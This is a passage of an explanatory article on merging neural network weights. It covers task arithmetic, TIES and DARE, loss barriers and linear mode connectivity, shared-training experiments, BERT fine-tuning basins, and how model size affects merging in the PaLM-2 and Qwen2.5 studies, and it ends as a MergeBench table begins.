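# How model size, pretraining and distance from shared weights affect model merging

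## What is model merging, and how is its success measured?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. The simplest form averages each weight across the models. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) contrast merging with an ensemble, where every model runs on every input and a rule combines their outputs. Running an ensemble of eight models takes about eight times as much computation as running a single model made by merging them. Merging is popular among people who share models freely. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) estimates that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models.

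Averaging the weights of two good networks often produces another good network when both are fine-tuned copies of one large pretrained model, but usually doesn't when they were trained separately from random starting points. It is a little surprising that averaging ever works, because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated, non-linear way, which leaves no general reason to expect a good result. The two cases differ in model size, pretraining and how far apart the weights end up, and much of the research on merging is about which of these differences matter.

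### Base models, experts and task vectors

A network's weights are the numbers that determine what output it computes from an input. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on some set of data. A network with a billion weights is a point in a billion-dimensional space. One can average two such points or draw a line between them if the networks have the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

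Training now usually happens in two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and uses a smaller, more specific dataset, such as maths problems or photographs of traffic signs. The pretrained model is the *base model*, and a copy of it fine-tuned on one task or domain is an *expert*.

Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ for the weights of n experts. Plain averaging leaves the base model out:

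merged weights = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed working with differences instead. Subtracting the base model's weights from an expert's gives that expert's *task vector*, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. *Task arithmetic* adds the task vectors together, scales the sum by a factor λ, and adds the result to the base model:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

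With λ = 1/n, task arithmetic is the same as plain averaging. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in one expert and 0.48 in another, the two task vectors have entries of +0.06 and −0.02 for that weight. Averaging gives 0.52, and task arithmetic with λ = 1 gives 0.54. Both values differ from those the experts learned, and only testing the merged model can show whether that does any harm.

Task vectors can also be subtracted to make a model worse at a task. Ilharco and colleagues took CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, and subtracted task vectors for eight image classification tasks. In the largest version they tried, average accuracy on the targeted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector with matching magnitudes in each layer reduced accuracy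 on the targeted tasks far less, so the direction of a task vector evidently carries information about its task.

Merging experiments often use two refinements of task arithmetic, both meant to reduce collisions like the one between +0.06 and −0.02. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) first trims each task vector, keeping only its largest entries (the top 20% by default) and setting the rest to zero. Then, for each weight, it finds the sign with the greater total magnitude across the task vectors and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), drops a random fraction p of each task vector's entries, often 90% or more, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected change the same. One then merges the thinned vectors by task arithmetic, TIES or some other rule.

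The choice of λ can matter more than the choice of method. When Yadav and colleagues merged experts built on the image model ViT-B/32, task arithmetic reached an average accuracy of 70.1% with λ tuned on validation data. With λ fixed at 0.4, it reached 60.4%, which is worse than the 65.8% from plain averaging. TIES, also tuned, reached 73.6%.

### The loss barrier

The average of two models lies at the midpoint of the straight line between them in weight space, so a natural check is to follow the loss along that line. Let α run from 0 at the first model to 1 at the second. The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss along the way exceeds what one would get by interpolating between the two endpoint losses:

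barrier = max over α of { L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] }

Suppose the endpoint losses are 0.20 and 0.30, and the loss at the midpoint is 0.90. Interpolating between the endpoint losses gives 0.25 at the midpoint, so the excess is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The barrier is the maximum excess over the whole line, so it is at least 0.65, and exactly 0.65 if the excess peaks at the midpoint. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) both report that it usually peaks near the midpoint.

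Definitions of the barrier vary, which changes the numbers. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses the formula above and credits it to Entezari and colleagues. Kiss and colleagues, like Crisostomi, subtract the mean of the two endpoint losses at every point on the line, assuming that the endpoints have roughly equal losses. If they don't, this definition gives a barrier even when the loss rises in a straight line. For example, a loss that rose linearly from 0.20 to 0.30 would have a barrier of 0.05, because the worse endpoint is 0.05 above the mean. Song and Zheng subtract the loss of the worse endpoint, which would change the 0.65 in the example above to 0.60. These differences don't matter much when a barrier is huge, but they can decide borderline cases.

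Two trained models have *linear mode connectivity* when the barrier between them is close to zero. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced the term in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They trained pairs of copies of one network on differently shuffled data, then measured classification error, rather than loss, at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the copies. They counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2% above the mean of the endpoints. Others set the cut-off at the level of the measurement noise. Whether two models count as connected therefore depends on the quantity measured and the tolerance chosen.

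A *basin* is, loosely, a region of weight space where performance stays nearly constant. Song and Zheng define it precisely by taking a trained model at a minimum of the loss, choosing a tolerance ε, and including the surrounding weights whose loss is less than ε above that model's. A larger ε gives a larger basin. People often infer from a low barrier that two models share a basin, but the barrier is measured only along the line between them. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP twice on ImageNet and mapped loss and error over the whole plane through the base model and the two fine-tuned copies. The contours were bowl-shaped, and none of the three models sat at the bottom, which is why an average of them could beat all three. The plane is still only a two-dimensional slice of a space with millions of dimensions.

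### Averaging for one task and combining several

People merge models for two quite different reasons, and evidence about one often gets used as evidence about the other.

The first is to get a better model for a single task. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with different settings, such as learning rate and data augmentation, and averaged the resulting weights into a "model soup" instead of keeping only the best run. The models all share one task and therefore one loss, so the barrier between two of them is almost a direct measure of success. If it is low, their average will be about as good as they are, or better.

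The second is to combine experts on different tasks into one model that can do all of them. Here a low barrier on one task's loss guarantees little. Suppose expert A has a loss of 0.20 on task A, and expert B, which never trained on task A, has a loss of 1.80 on it. If the model made by averaging their weights has a loss of 1.00 on task A, that equals the midpoint of the two experts' losses, so by definition there is no barrier at that point. But the merged model's loss is still five times expert A's. Task B has to be measured separately, and the result could be better or worse.

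Adding two task vectors at λ = 1 gives the merged model θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂. This point is the fourth corner of a parallelogram whose other corners are the base model and the two experts. It doesn't lie on the line between the experts, so measuring the barrier along that line doesn't test the merged model.

Crisostomi organises the thesis around a related distinction between networks trained separately on the same task and experts from one base model. For the separately trained networks, the main obstacle is permutation symmetry. Reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections leaves its outputs unchanged, so matching units can be in different places in the two networks. Experts from one base model mostly avoid this problem because they start out aligned. Their problem is interference between tasks, which would disappear under weight disentanglement, the property that each task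 vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs.

### Which score?

Users of a merged model care about its raw accuracy, the share of test items it gets right. Raw accuracy is less useful for studying merging, because it also reflects how hard the task is and how good the experts were before merging. Ilharco and colleagues therefore used *normalised performance*, the merged model's accuracy on each task divided by the accuracy of that task's own expert. A value of 1 (or 100%) means the merged model is as accurate as the expert. On their eight image tasks, merges of two experts averaged 98.9%, and the best merge of all eight reached 91.2%.

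The two measures can rank the same pair of merges in opposite orders. Yadav and colleagues applied TIES to experts built on two sizes of the text model T5:

| Model | Experts' average score | Merged model's score | Merged ÷ experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base (smaller) | 82.8 | 73.9 | 89.3% |
| T5-Large | 88.8 | 76.9 | 86.6% |

The last column divides the averages, which is not quite the same as averaging the ratios task by task. The merged T5-Large scores three points higher, so it is the better model to use, but this comparison counts against the idea that larger models lose less in merging.

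Normalised performance also has a weakness. Its realistic floor is above zero, because the base model can already do some of each task before any merging. In the experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, the base ViT-B/32 version of CLIP averaged 48.3% on the eight tasks and its experts averaged 90.2%, so the base model alone would have a normalised score of about 54%. For the larger ViT-L/14, the averages were 64.8% and 94.0%, which would give the base model a score of 69%. A bigger or better-pretrained model therefore starts with a higher normalised score, whether or not it merges well. To address this, *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) reports both absolute and normalised accuracy, with the base model as a lower bound and the experts as an upper bound.

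One can also build the floor into the score. Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026), in *SimMerge*, define the "gap closed" as

(merged − reference) / (expert − reference)

where the reference is the score of the other models in the merge, the ones that had no fine-tuning on the task in question. Put the base model in that role and apply the formula to the CLIP figures. A merge with a normalised score of 90% would close 78% of the gap for ViT-B/32, but only 68% for ViT-L/14. Bolton and colleagues also show how much the choice of comparison colours a result. Their two-model merges of 7-billion-parameter language models scored on average 14.5% below the task's expert and 28.0% above the other model. These are the same merges.

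For tasks that none of the experts trained on, there is no expert score to divide by, so Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, divide by the base model's score instead. They call both ratios normalised performance. A value of 1 means that the merged model matches the expert on a training task, but only that it matches the base model on an unseen task. The ratio for unseen tasks also makes gains look larger when the base model is weak, because the denominator is small.

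A merge can do well on new data and badly on familiar data, or the reverse. In the soup experiment of Wortsman and colleagues, the average of all 72 models scored 79.97% on ImageNet, which the models were fine-tuned for, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%. On five altered versions of the benchmark that test robustness, with images such as sketches and unusual photographs, the average scored 51.45% and the best single model 47.83%. A more selective soup, which added a model only if accuracy on held-out data did not drop, beat the best single model on both ImageNet and the altered versions.

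An average over tasks can hide poor performance on one of them. A merged model that retains 100% of its experts' performance on three tasks and 60% on a fourth has the same mean as one that retains 90% on all four, but it would poorly suit anyone who needs the fourth task. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) therefore also checks the task on which the merged model does worst, its performance on data outside the training domains, and how much of the base model's original knowledge it retains.

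## How much training must two models share before they can be averaged?

Two experts made from one base model share all of its pretraining, so comparing them can't show how much shared training is needed for averaging to work. Frankle and colleagues varied the amount of shared training directly, by training networks from scratch and changing how long each one trained before they split it into two copies. Much of the later thinking about common ancestry and merging comes from this procedure, called *instability analysis*.

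### Instability analysis

The procedure goes like this:

1. Start a network from random weights and train it for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, giving each its own random order of training examples and its own random alterations of the images.
4. Follow the straight line between the two finished copies and record how far the error rises above the mean of the endpoints.
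5. Repeat with other values of k.

At k = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights. If k is the full length of training, they are the same network and the barrier is zero by definition. So the barrier must vanish at some k, and the interesting question is how early that happens.

Frankle and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers. At k = 0, four of the five failed completely, with error along the line rising to the level of random guessing. The exception was LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, whose error rose by less than a percentage point. With more shared training the barrier shrank in every case, and it fell below their 2% cut-off fairly early:

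| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | None, given the same starting weights |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1,000 steps (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 passes through the data (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes through the data (20%) |

These figures are for test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 needed more shared training, and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at the latest split tested.

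This pattern comes from the state the network had reached by step k, rather than from the shorter separate training that follows a later split. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, with the schedule of step sizes restarted from the beginning, so that copies that split later no longer had fewer steps in which to drift apart. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

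Later work has supported this finding but made the threshold less clear. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment, including on the deeper ResNet-110, and again finds that the later the models split, the lower the loss along the line between their weights. It also reports that the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends around a point) varies along the line even when the loss itself barely changes.

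Shuffled data disturbs the copies at every step after the split, which makes it hard to tell when the damage happens. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Butterfly Effect* by training both copies on the same data in the same order and changing one copy's weights only once, at the split. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier at the end of training. The same sort of change 0.5% of the way through did much less harm. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, caused a barrier.

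So stability keeps growing throughout training, and there is no special moment when a network becomes safe to copy. The 3% that Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20 is roughly when it can withstand the noise of ordinary training. A noisier procedure would presumably push that point later. Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches and a longer warm-up (a period of small steps at the start) made networks more stable, but even their most stable settings left a barrier when the change came at the very start.

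They also tried to lower the barriers by weight matching, which reorders one copy's hidden units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. This didn't help at all. The copies had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with its units in a different order, although a better matching method might have found a match that theirs missed.

### When the copies train on different data

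All of these copies trained on the same data after the split. Experts usually train on different data, and *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) covers that case for language models. The copies share a "seed phase" of ordinary training, then each continues on one of eight domains of text. With no seed phase, averaging the experts gave perplexities in the thousands, even though they had the same random starting weights. Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, so lower is better. Ordinary models of the two sizes tested scored below 20 on the same domains.

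Averaging worked best when the seed phase took up about 60–70% of all training. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 3% figure, because the two measure different things. The total training budget was fixed, so a longer seed phase also meant shorter separate training, an effect that Frankle and colleagues had controlled for. The 60–70% figure is also based on the quality of the averaged model rather than the height of a barrier.

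Shared training was also not enough to make a plain average perform well. For models with 350 million parameters and half the budget spent on the seed phase, averaging all eight experts equally gave a perplexity of 19.9 on the training domains, compared with 16.3 for a single model trained in the ordinary way. Weighting the experts by their estimated relevance to each domain lowered the perplexity to 15.1. Most of that gain came from selecting relevant experts rather than combining them, since using only the most relevant expert already gave 15.3.

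*An Empirical Study of Multimodal Model Merging* (2023) reports the same trade-off for networks that handle images and text with separate sets of weights. Longer shared training made the merged model better but the separate models worse, because they had less time left to specialise. The best merged model came after 100,000 steps of shared training, which made the separate models only slightly worse.

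### Fine-tuning from a pretrained model

Pretraining is a very long shared phase, usually on a different task from the one that follows. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) studied how it affects the loss along the line between two models' weights. They trained pairs of ResNet-50 models on four image datasets: chest X-rays, and the photographs, clip art and quick sketches from DomainNet. Some pairs started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights.

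The pretrained pairs had no barrier, and some models on the line between them did slightly better than either endpoint. The pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers. Starting both models in a pair from the same random weights made the barriers slightly smaller, but they were still large. This agrees with what Frankle and colleagues found at k = 0.

Neyshabur and colleagues also extended the line past both models until performance got worse. They were looking for a basin, which they defined as a convex set of weights (one that contains the line between any two of its points) where the loss stays close to its average and rises just outside the set. Although they tested only a single line for each pair, they concluded that each pretrained pair lay in one such basin. On DomainNet's photographs, the average test error in the basin was 21.1%, with a typical deviation of at most about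 0.4 percentage points.

Pretraining also kept the models closer together, but distance alone doesn't seem to explain which pairs had a barrier. On clip art, two pretrained models were 178 apart, while two models trained from random weights were 822 apart. On chest X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, and the randomly initialised pair still had a barrier. Two pretrained models fine-tuned on quick sketches were 219 apart and had no barrier. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ.

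Another experiment comes closer to merging experts. The DomainNet datasets all have the same 345 classes, so one can average a model fine-tuned on clip art with one fine-tuned on photographs and test the result on either dataset. Neyshabur and colleagues found that accuracy rose in the middle of the line between the two models' weights, and took this as a sign that the pretrained models for all three domains share one basin. This is encouraging for merging, but these models do the same task on different styles of picture, and experts for translation and arithmetic have much less in common.

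In the X-ray experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues also found a small barrier between the best and final checkpoints of a single run that started from random weights. The barrier appeared even though the final checkpoint continued from the best one and so shared all of its training.

People have sometimes overstated these results. Neyshabur and colleagues ran experiments with one architecture on images, and said that transfer in text has a different character. They did not prove that any two models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint lie in the same basin, but *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) restates their results as a theorem to that effect and derives linear mode connectivity as a corollary. The derivation also assumes that the basin is roughly convex, which is most of what it sets out to show.

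### One base model, two basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found counterexamples in text models. They studied copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, fine-tuned on three classification tasks. Within each task, the copies differed only in the random seed. For many pairs, the loss stayed low along the straight line between the two copies' weights, but for others it rose sharply.

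They grouped the copies by *convexity gap*, a stricter measure than the loss barrier. It is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, so it also detects a bump that doesn't rise above the level of the endpoints. On two of the tasks, the copies formed two distinct clusters, which they call separate basins, with low gaps inside each cluster and higher ones between them.

The clearest case is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. Of 100 fine-tuned models, 88 fell into one cluster and 12 into the other. The two clusters had similar average accuracies on MNLI itself, 84.4% and 83.9%, but their performance diverged on HANS, a set of test sentences designed to catch models that use shortcuts.

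One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. This fails on pairs such as "The nurse called the pilot" and "The pilot called the nurse". On HANS cases of this kind, where the right answer is always "no", the larger cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy and the smaller one 9.6%. Both did worse than guessing, which would give 50%.

The models in the larger cluster also used a shortcut, tending to judge that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it, as if "If the train is late, we will wait" implied that the train is late. The smaller cluster did better on tests of that mistake. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster had learned to use sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Averaging models from the two clusters mixes these different ways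 of solving the task and produces a model that performs worse than either original.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), the source of the MNLI models, had already reported the behavioural differences. Accuracy on the word-reuse cases ranged from 5% to 55% among models with nearly equal MNLI scores. Juneja and colleagues linked these differences to the loss along the line. They also found that longer fine-tuning doesn't bring the clusters back together in models trained to spot duplicate questions. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those in the middle of either cluster moved deeper into it.

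The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. On duplicate questions, the clusters' scores on the diagnostic set differed only slightly (43.6 and 42.4 out of 100), and ordinary validation scores predicted the clusters better than the diagnostic set did. On the third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the "cluster" was one model out of 48. Even on MNLI, with a split of 88 to 12, only about a fifth of randomly chosen pairs would have one model from each group, so most pairs with a common ancestor could still be averaged.

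One could also object that these models didn't start from entirely the same weights. Fine-tuning BERT as a classifier adds a new output layer, and on MNLI the random seed set that layer's starting weights as well as the order of the data. The new layer seems to matter, because the gaps became much smaller when Juneja and colleagues trained it first, with the rest of the network frozen, before fine-tuning everything.

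But it can't be the full explanation. The odd model out in the grammar task came from a set of runs that apparently differed only in data order. Kwok and colleagues later produced barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT that were identical except for one small change to the weights. The earlier in fine-tuning they made the change, the higher the barrier was. The same held for OLMo, a more modern language model, fine-tuned on maths problems. Pretrained networks were still far more stable than randomly initialised ones, though longer pretraining didn't always make them more stable.

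*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures with an added box that gave away the answer, then fine-tuned them on pictures without the box. With a large learning rate, the fine-tuned model stopped relying on the box and lost its linear connection to the base model. As with BERT, the barrier went along with a different way of solving the task, but here it was between a base model and its own fine-tuned version.

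### Is common ancestry necessary or sufficient?

Shared training is strictly neither sufficient nor necessary for a low barrier between two models. The BERT clusters and the broken link between parent and child show that it isn't sufficient, and sharing only random starting weights usually helps very little. It isn't necessary because there are other ways to get a low barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) names two common routes to linear mode connectivity: sharing early training, and reordering one network's units to match the other's. Sufficiently wide networks can sometimes be linearly connected without either.

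Common ancestry has still worked well as a rule of thumb. Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained starting point the most important factor behind strong connectivity in large language models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared two very different kinds of further training: GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients, and evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. It reports no significant barrier between the resulting language models at any stage of training on a sequence of tasks. However, it checked only three points between each pair and measured accuracy instead of loss, so it could have missed a narrow barrier.

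*Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives a roughly accurate summary of the current view, which is that a long shared training history makes large pretrained models promising candidates for merging but doesn't guarantee that any two fine-tuned copies will merge safely. If two models have the same task, researchers can check them directly. Juneja and colleagues tested each pair on 512 examples at intervals of a tenth along the line between their weights, which took about a minute of computing per pair.

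## Do larger models merge better?

Averaging experts from one base model usually works, but the results vary a lot, and many people think model size explains much of the variation. Larger models tend to keep more of their experts' performance after merging. However, they also tend to be better models before merging, and it is hard to separate these two advantages.

### Merging PaLM-2 at four sizes

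The best-known evidence comes from *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*. Yadav and colleagues used PaLM-2, a family of language models from Google, at sizes of 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters (weights). At each size, they used both the pretrained model and a version that had been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on a wide range of tasks phrased as instructions. They fine-tuned each of these eight base models separately on eight tasks, which gave 64 experts. They then merged two to eight experts at a time using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and a combination of DARE and TIES, for a total of 384 merges.

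Larger models generally kept more of the experts' performance on the tasks the experts were trained on, and lost less performance as more experts were merged. How the base model was trained also mattered a great deal. With the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, normalised performance fell from 0.66 for merges of two experts to 0.39 for merges of eight. With the instruction-tuned model of the same size, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86.

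Part of this difference may have little to do with merging, because instruction tuning raises the floor for normalised performance. Experts made from an instruction-tuned model may also have less left to learn, so their task vectors would be smaller and interfere less. That would be an advantage in merging, but these scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

At the largest sizes, the four methods gave very similar results. TIES and DARE may do no better than plain averaging there because task vectors have little harmful interference left to reduce. The results could also be similar because merged models already score nearly as well as their experts, which leaves little room for one method to beat another.

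Yadav and colleagues also compared merging with multitask training, which means fine-tuning one copy of the base model on the data for all the tasks together. On tasks that neither model had trained on, merges of eight large experts often did better than the multitask model. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested other models in *MergeBench* and found that multitask training was generally stronger on the training tasks, while merged models kept more of the base model's other abilities. They suggest that merged models keep these abilities because merging scales down the task vectors or discards parts of them, which keeps the weights closer to the base model's.

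### A scaling law for merged models

Four sizes of one model family show a trend, but they don't give a formula for it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for one by making 10,506 merged models. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, at seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At each size they trained nine experts: five in areas of mathematics, three in sciences and one in code. They merged between one and nine of these at a time and measured the loss on held-out text from each domain. (A "merge" of one is just a single expert, possibly with its task vector scaled down.)

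They found that the following formula fits the results closely:

expected loss = L* + B·N^(−β) + A₀·N^(−γ) / (k + b)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters and k is the number of experts in the merge. The loss is "expected" in the sense of an average over different choices of k experts. The other terms are constants, which Wang and colleagues fitted separately for each domain and merging method:

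- L* is the loss that would remain however large the model became and however many experts one merged.
- B·N^(−β) is the part of the loss that shrinks as the model grows, and β sets how quickly it shrinks. Together with L*, it makes up the *floor*, the loss that a model of a given size would approach with more and more experts.
- A₀·N^(−γ) / (k + b) is the *tail*, the part that shrinks as one adds experts. A₀ sets how large it is, and γ sets how quickly it shrinks with model size.
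- b is a small correction for the first few experts.

For plain averaging, the formula accounts for at least 98% of the variation in each domain. The experiments cover models with up to 72 billion parameters and k up to nine, but some of the per-domain results for the largest model are predictions from the fit rather than measurements.

The constants show how much size changes the benefit of adding experts. Take biology with plain averaging, where L* = 0.639, B = 0.620, β = 0.372, A₀ = 0.159, b = 0.023 and γ is practically zero. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the floor is 0.639 + 0.620 × 0.5^(−0.372), or about 1.44. The tail is 0.155 with one expert and 0.018 with nine, so going from one to nine lowers the loss by about 0.138. The same calculation for code, where γ is 0.137, gives a different pattern:

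| Domain | Model size | Loss with one expert | Loss with nine experts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.5 billion | 1.597 | 1.459 | 0.138 |
| Biology | 32 billion | 0.965 | 0.827 | 0.138 |
| Code | 0.5 billion | 0.623 | 0.570 | 0.053 |
| Code | 32 billion | 0.369 | 0.338 | 0.030 |

In biology, a model 64 times larger gains exactly as much from the extra experts as the smaller one. In code it gains a little over half as much, because the larger model has a smaller tail to remove. Biology is more typical. With plain averaging, a 64-fold increase in size shrinks the tail by 43% in code, 11% in mathematical analysis and less than 4% in the other seven domains. In another version of the fit, γ was slightly below zero for algebra, biology and chemistry, so the tail grew a little with size.

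The measured losses don't show a steady trend with model size either. When Wang and colleagues merged with DARE, increasing the number of experts from one to eight lowered the average loss across domains by 0.035 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.057 at 32 billion and 0.039 at 72 billion.

They nevertheless conclude that larger models are easier to merge. They mean that larger models have a lower loss for a given number of experts and need fewer experts to get close to the floor. The first criterion is weak, since larger language models usually have a lower loss even without merging. The second is closer to what people normally mean by easy merging, but it depends on the tail. In code, the number of experts needed to get within 0.01 of the floor falls from eight for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to five for the 32-billion-parameter model. In biology, it stays at about 18, which is twice as many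 experts as they had.

The formula is more useful for deciding how many experts to merge. Typically, five experts gave 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six gave 90%. Wang and colleagues also predicted the whole curve quite well from merges of one, two and four experts, so one could estimate the benefit of more experts before merging them.

### Why the benefit falls off as 1/k

Wang and colleagues explain the shape of the tail with an argument that applies to averages of almost anything.

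Suppose the experts' task vectors are random draws from a distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the experts differ from one another in each direction. Merge k of them with equal weights, keeping the total weight fixed at c. The merged model is then

θ₀ + (c/k)(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ) = θ₀ + cμ + ε

where ε is the sampling error, the amount by which this particular set of experts misses the mean. On average ε is zero. Its covariance is c²Σ/k, because the average of k independent draws has 1/k of the variance of a single draw.

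Now approximate the loss near θ₀ + cμ by a slope and a curvature. Since ε is zero on average, the slope raises the loss for some sets of experts and lowers it for others, and these effects cancel. The curvature does not cancel, because in a bowl-shaped region a miss in either direction raises the loss. Its average contribution is

½ · c² · Tr(HΣ) / k

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the trace Tr(HΣ) adds up the curvature across directions, weighted by how much the experts differ along them. This is the tail, and the loss at θ₀ + cμ is the floor.

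Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and its loss is x². Each expert independently ends up at +1 or −1 with equal probability, so a single expert always has a loss of 1. The average of four experts has a variance of 1/4, so its expected loss is 0.25. With 16 experts, the expected loss is 0.0625.

The derivation assumes equal weights and a loss that is close to quadratic over the region where the sampling errors fall. The good fit is some evidence that the loss is close to quadratic there, but it is not evidence that merging works well, because the derivation puts no limit on the loss at θ₀ + cμ. If the average of all the experts were a poor model, the merged model's loss would still approach that high loss as 1/k.

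The size of the pool also matters. There is only one way to choose nine experts out of nine, so the merge of all nine has no sampling error. When k experts are drawn from a pool of nine, the sampling variance is proportional to 1/k − 1/9, which has the same shape as the 1/k curve but a different floor. The fitted floor lies below the loss of the nine-expert merge, so it is an extrapolation to merges with more experts of a similar kind, which nobody has trained.

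These experts may also have been unusually compatible. Wang and colleagues trained all nine with the same settings on solutions written by one model, DeepSeek-R1. Every task vector therefore presumably includes a similar change towards DeepSeek-R1's style of writing solutions, which averaging would preserve. However, they found the same shape of curve when they repeated the experiment with a mixture of publicly shared experts built on two of Meta's Llama models.

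### Does adding experts help or hurt?

According to the scaling law, merged models improve with more experts, but in the PaLM-2 experiments they got worse. These results can both be right because they come from different tests.

Yadav and colleagues measured normalised performance on the merged experts' own tasks. With a single expert, this is 1 by definition. Adding a second expert could raise it if the two tasks help each other, but it can fall much further than it can rise.

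Wang and colleagues instead averaged over all possible sets of k experts (or a sample of them, for the larger models), whether or not a set included an expert in the domain being tested. The relevant expert is in one out of nine sets at k = 1, five out of nine at k = 5, and every set at k = 9. Adding experts therefore improves the average partly by making it more likely that the relevant expert is included.

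Suppose each of nine experts has a loss of 0.4 on its own domain and 0.8 on the other eight, for an average of about 0.76. If a merge of all nine has a loss of 0.6 on every domain, merging has helped by the test of Wang and colleagues, because the merged model's average loss is lower than each expert's. But it has hurt by the test of Yadav and colleagues, because on every domain the merged model's loss is higher than the 0.4 of that domain's own expert.

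The Qwen2.5 results show signs of both effects. Wang and colleagues recorded how the loss on each domain changed when they added one more expert to a merge. At 32 billion parameters, adding a physics expert lowered the loss on biology by 0.074 on average, but adding an algebra expert raised the loss on physics by 0.026. Science experts generally helped with other sciences and slightly hurt mathematics, and mathematics experts slightly hurt the sciences.

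This interference also did not decrease with size. Adding a mathematics expert lowered the loss on science domains by an average of 0.014 at 7 billion parameters, but raised it by 0.011 at 14 billion and 0.013 at 32 billion. These changes are small and were measured with one merging method, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if larger models kept their tasks more separate.

A third test gives a result closer to the scaling law. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged publicly shared experts with overlapping or conflicting purposes. They used 12 experts for each of four Llama and Qwen3 base models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 15 sets of experts for each set size below 12, and tested every merged model on the same 16 general benchmarks. With task arithmetic, average accuracy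 rose steadily as they added experts, and eventually exceeded that of the base model and of every individual expert.

The improvement was small, though, generally less than one percentage point across all the benchmarks. TIES stayed close to the base model's accuracy. The benchmarks were the same for every merge and mostly didn't match what any one expert was trained for, so combining more experts could help even if the merged model didn't retain any particular expert's skill.

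Merging more experts is therefore useful if the merged model has to handle a wide range of tasks. If it only has to do two tasks, adding experts in six others is more likely to hurt its performance.

### MergeBench and its exceptions

He et al. built MergeBench, a set of models and tests for comparing merging methods, partly because PaLM-2 is not openly available. They also thought that the tasks in the PaLM-2 experiments, such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase identification, required too little reasoning. They used eight base models: two sizes each of Gemma-2 and Llama, in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. From each base model, they fine-tuned five separate experts, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, and then merged the five.

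They tried eight methods, one of them in two variants. The table gives the average score over all nine, with the worst and best in brackets. The last column covers tests outside the five areas, such as general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation, and compares the merged models with the base model instead of the experts.

| Base model | Normalised performance (%) | General ability kept (%) |
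|---|---|---|
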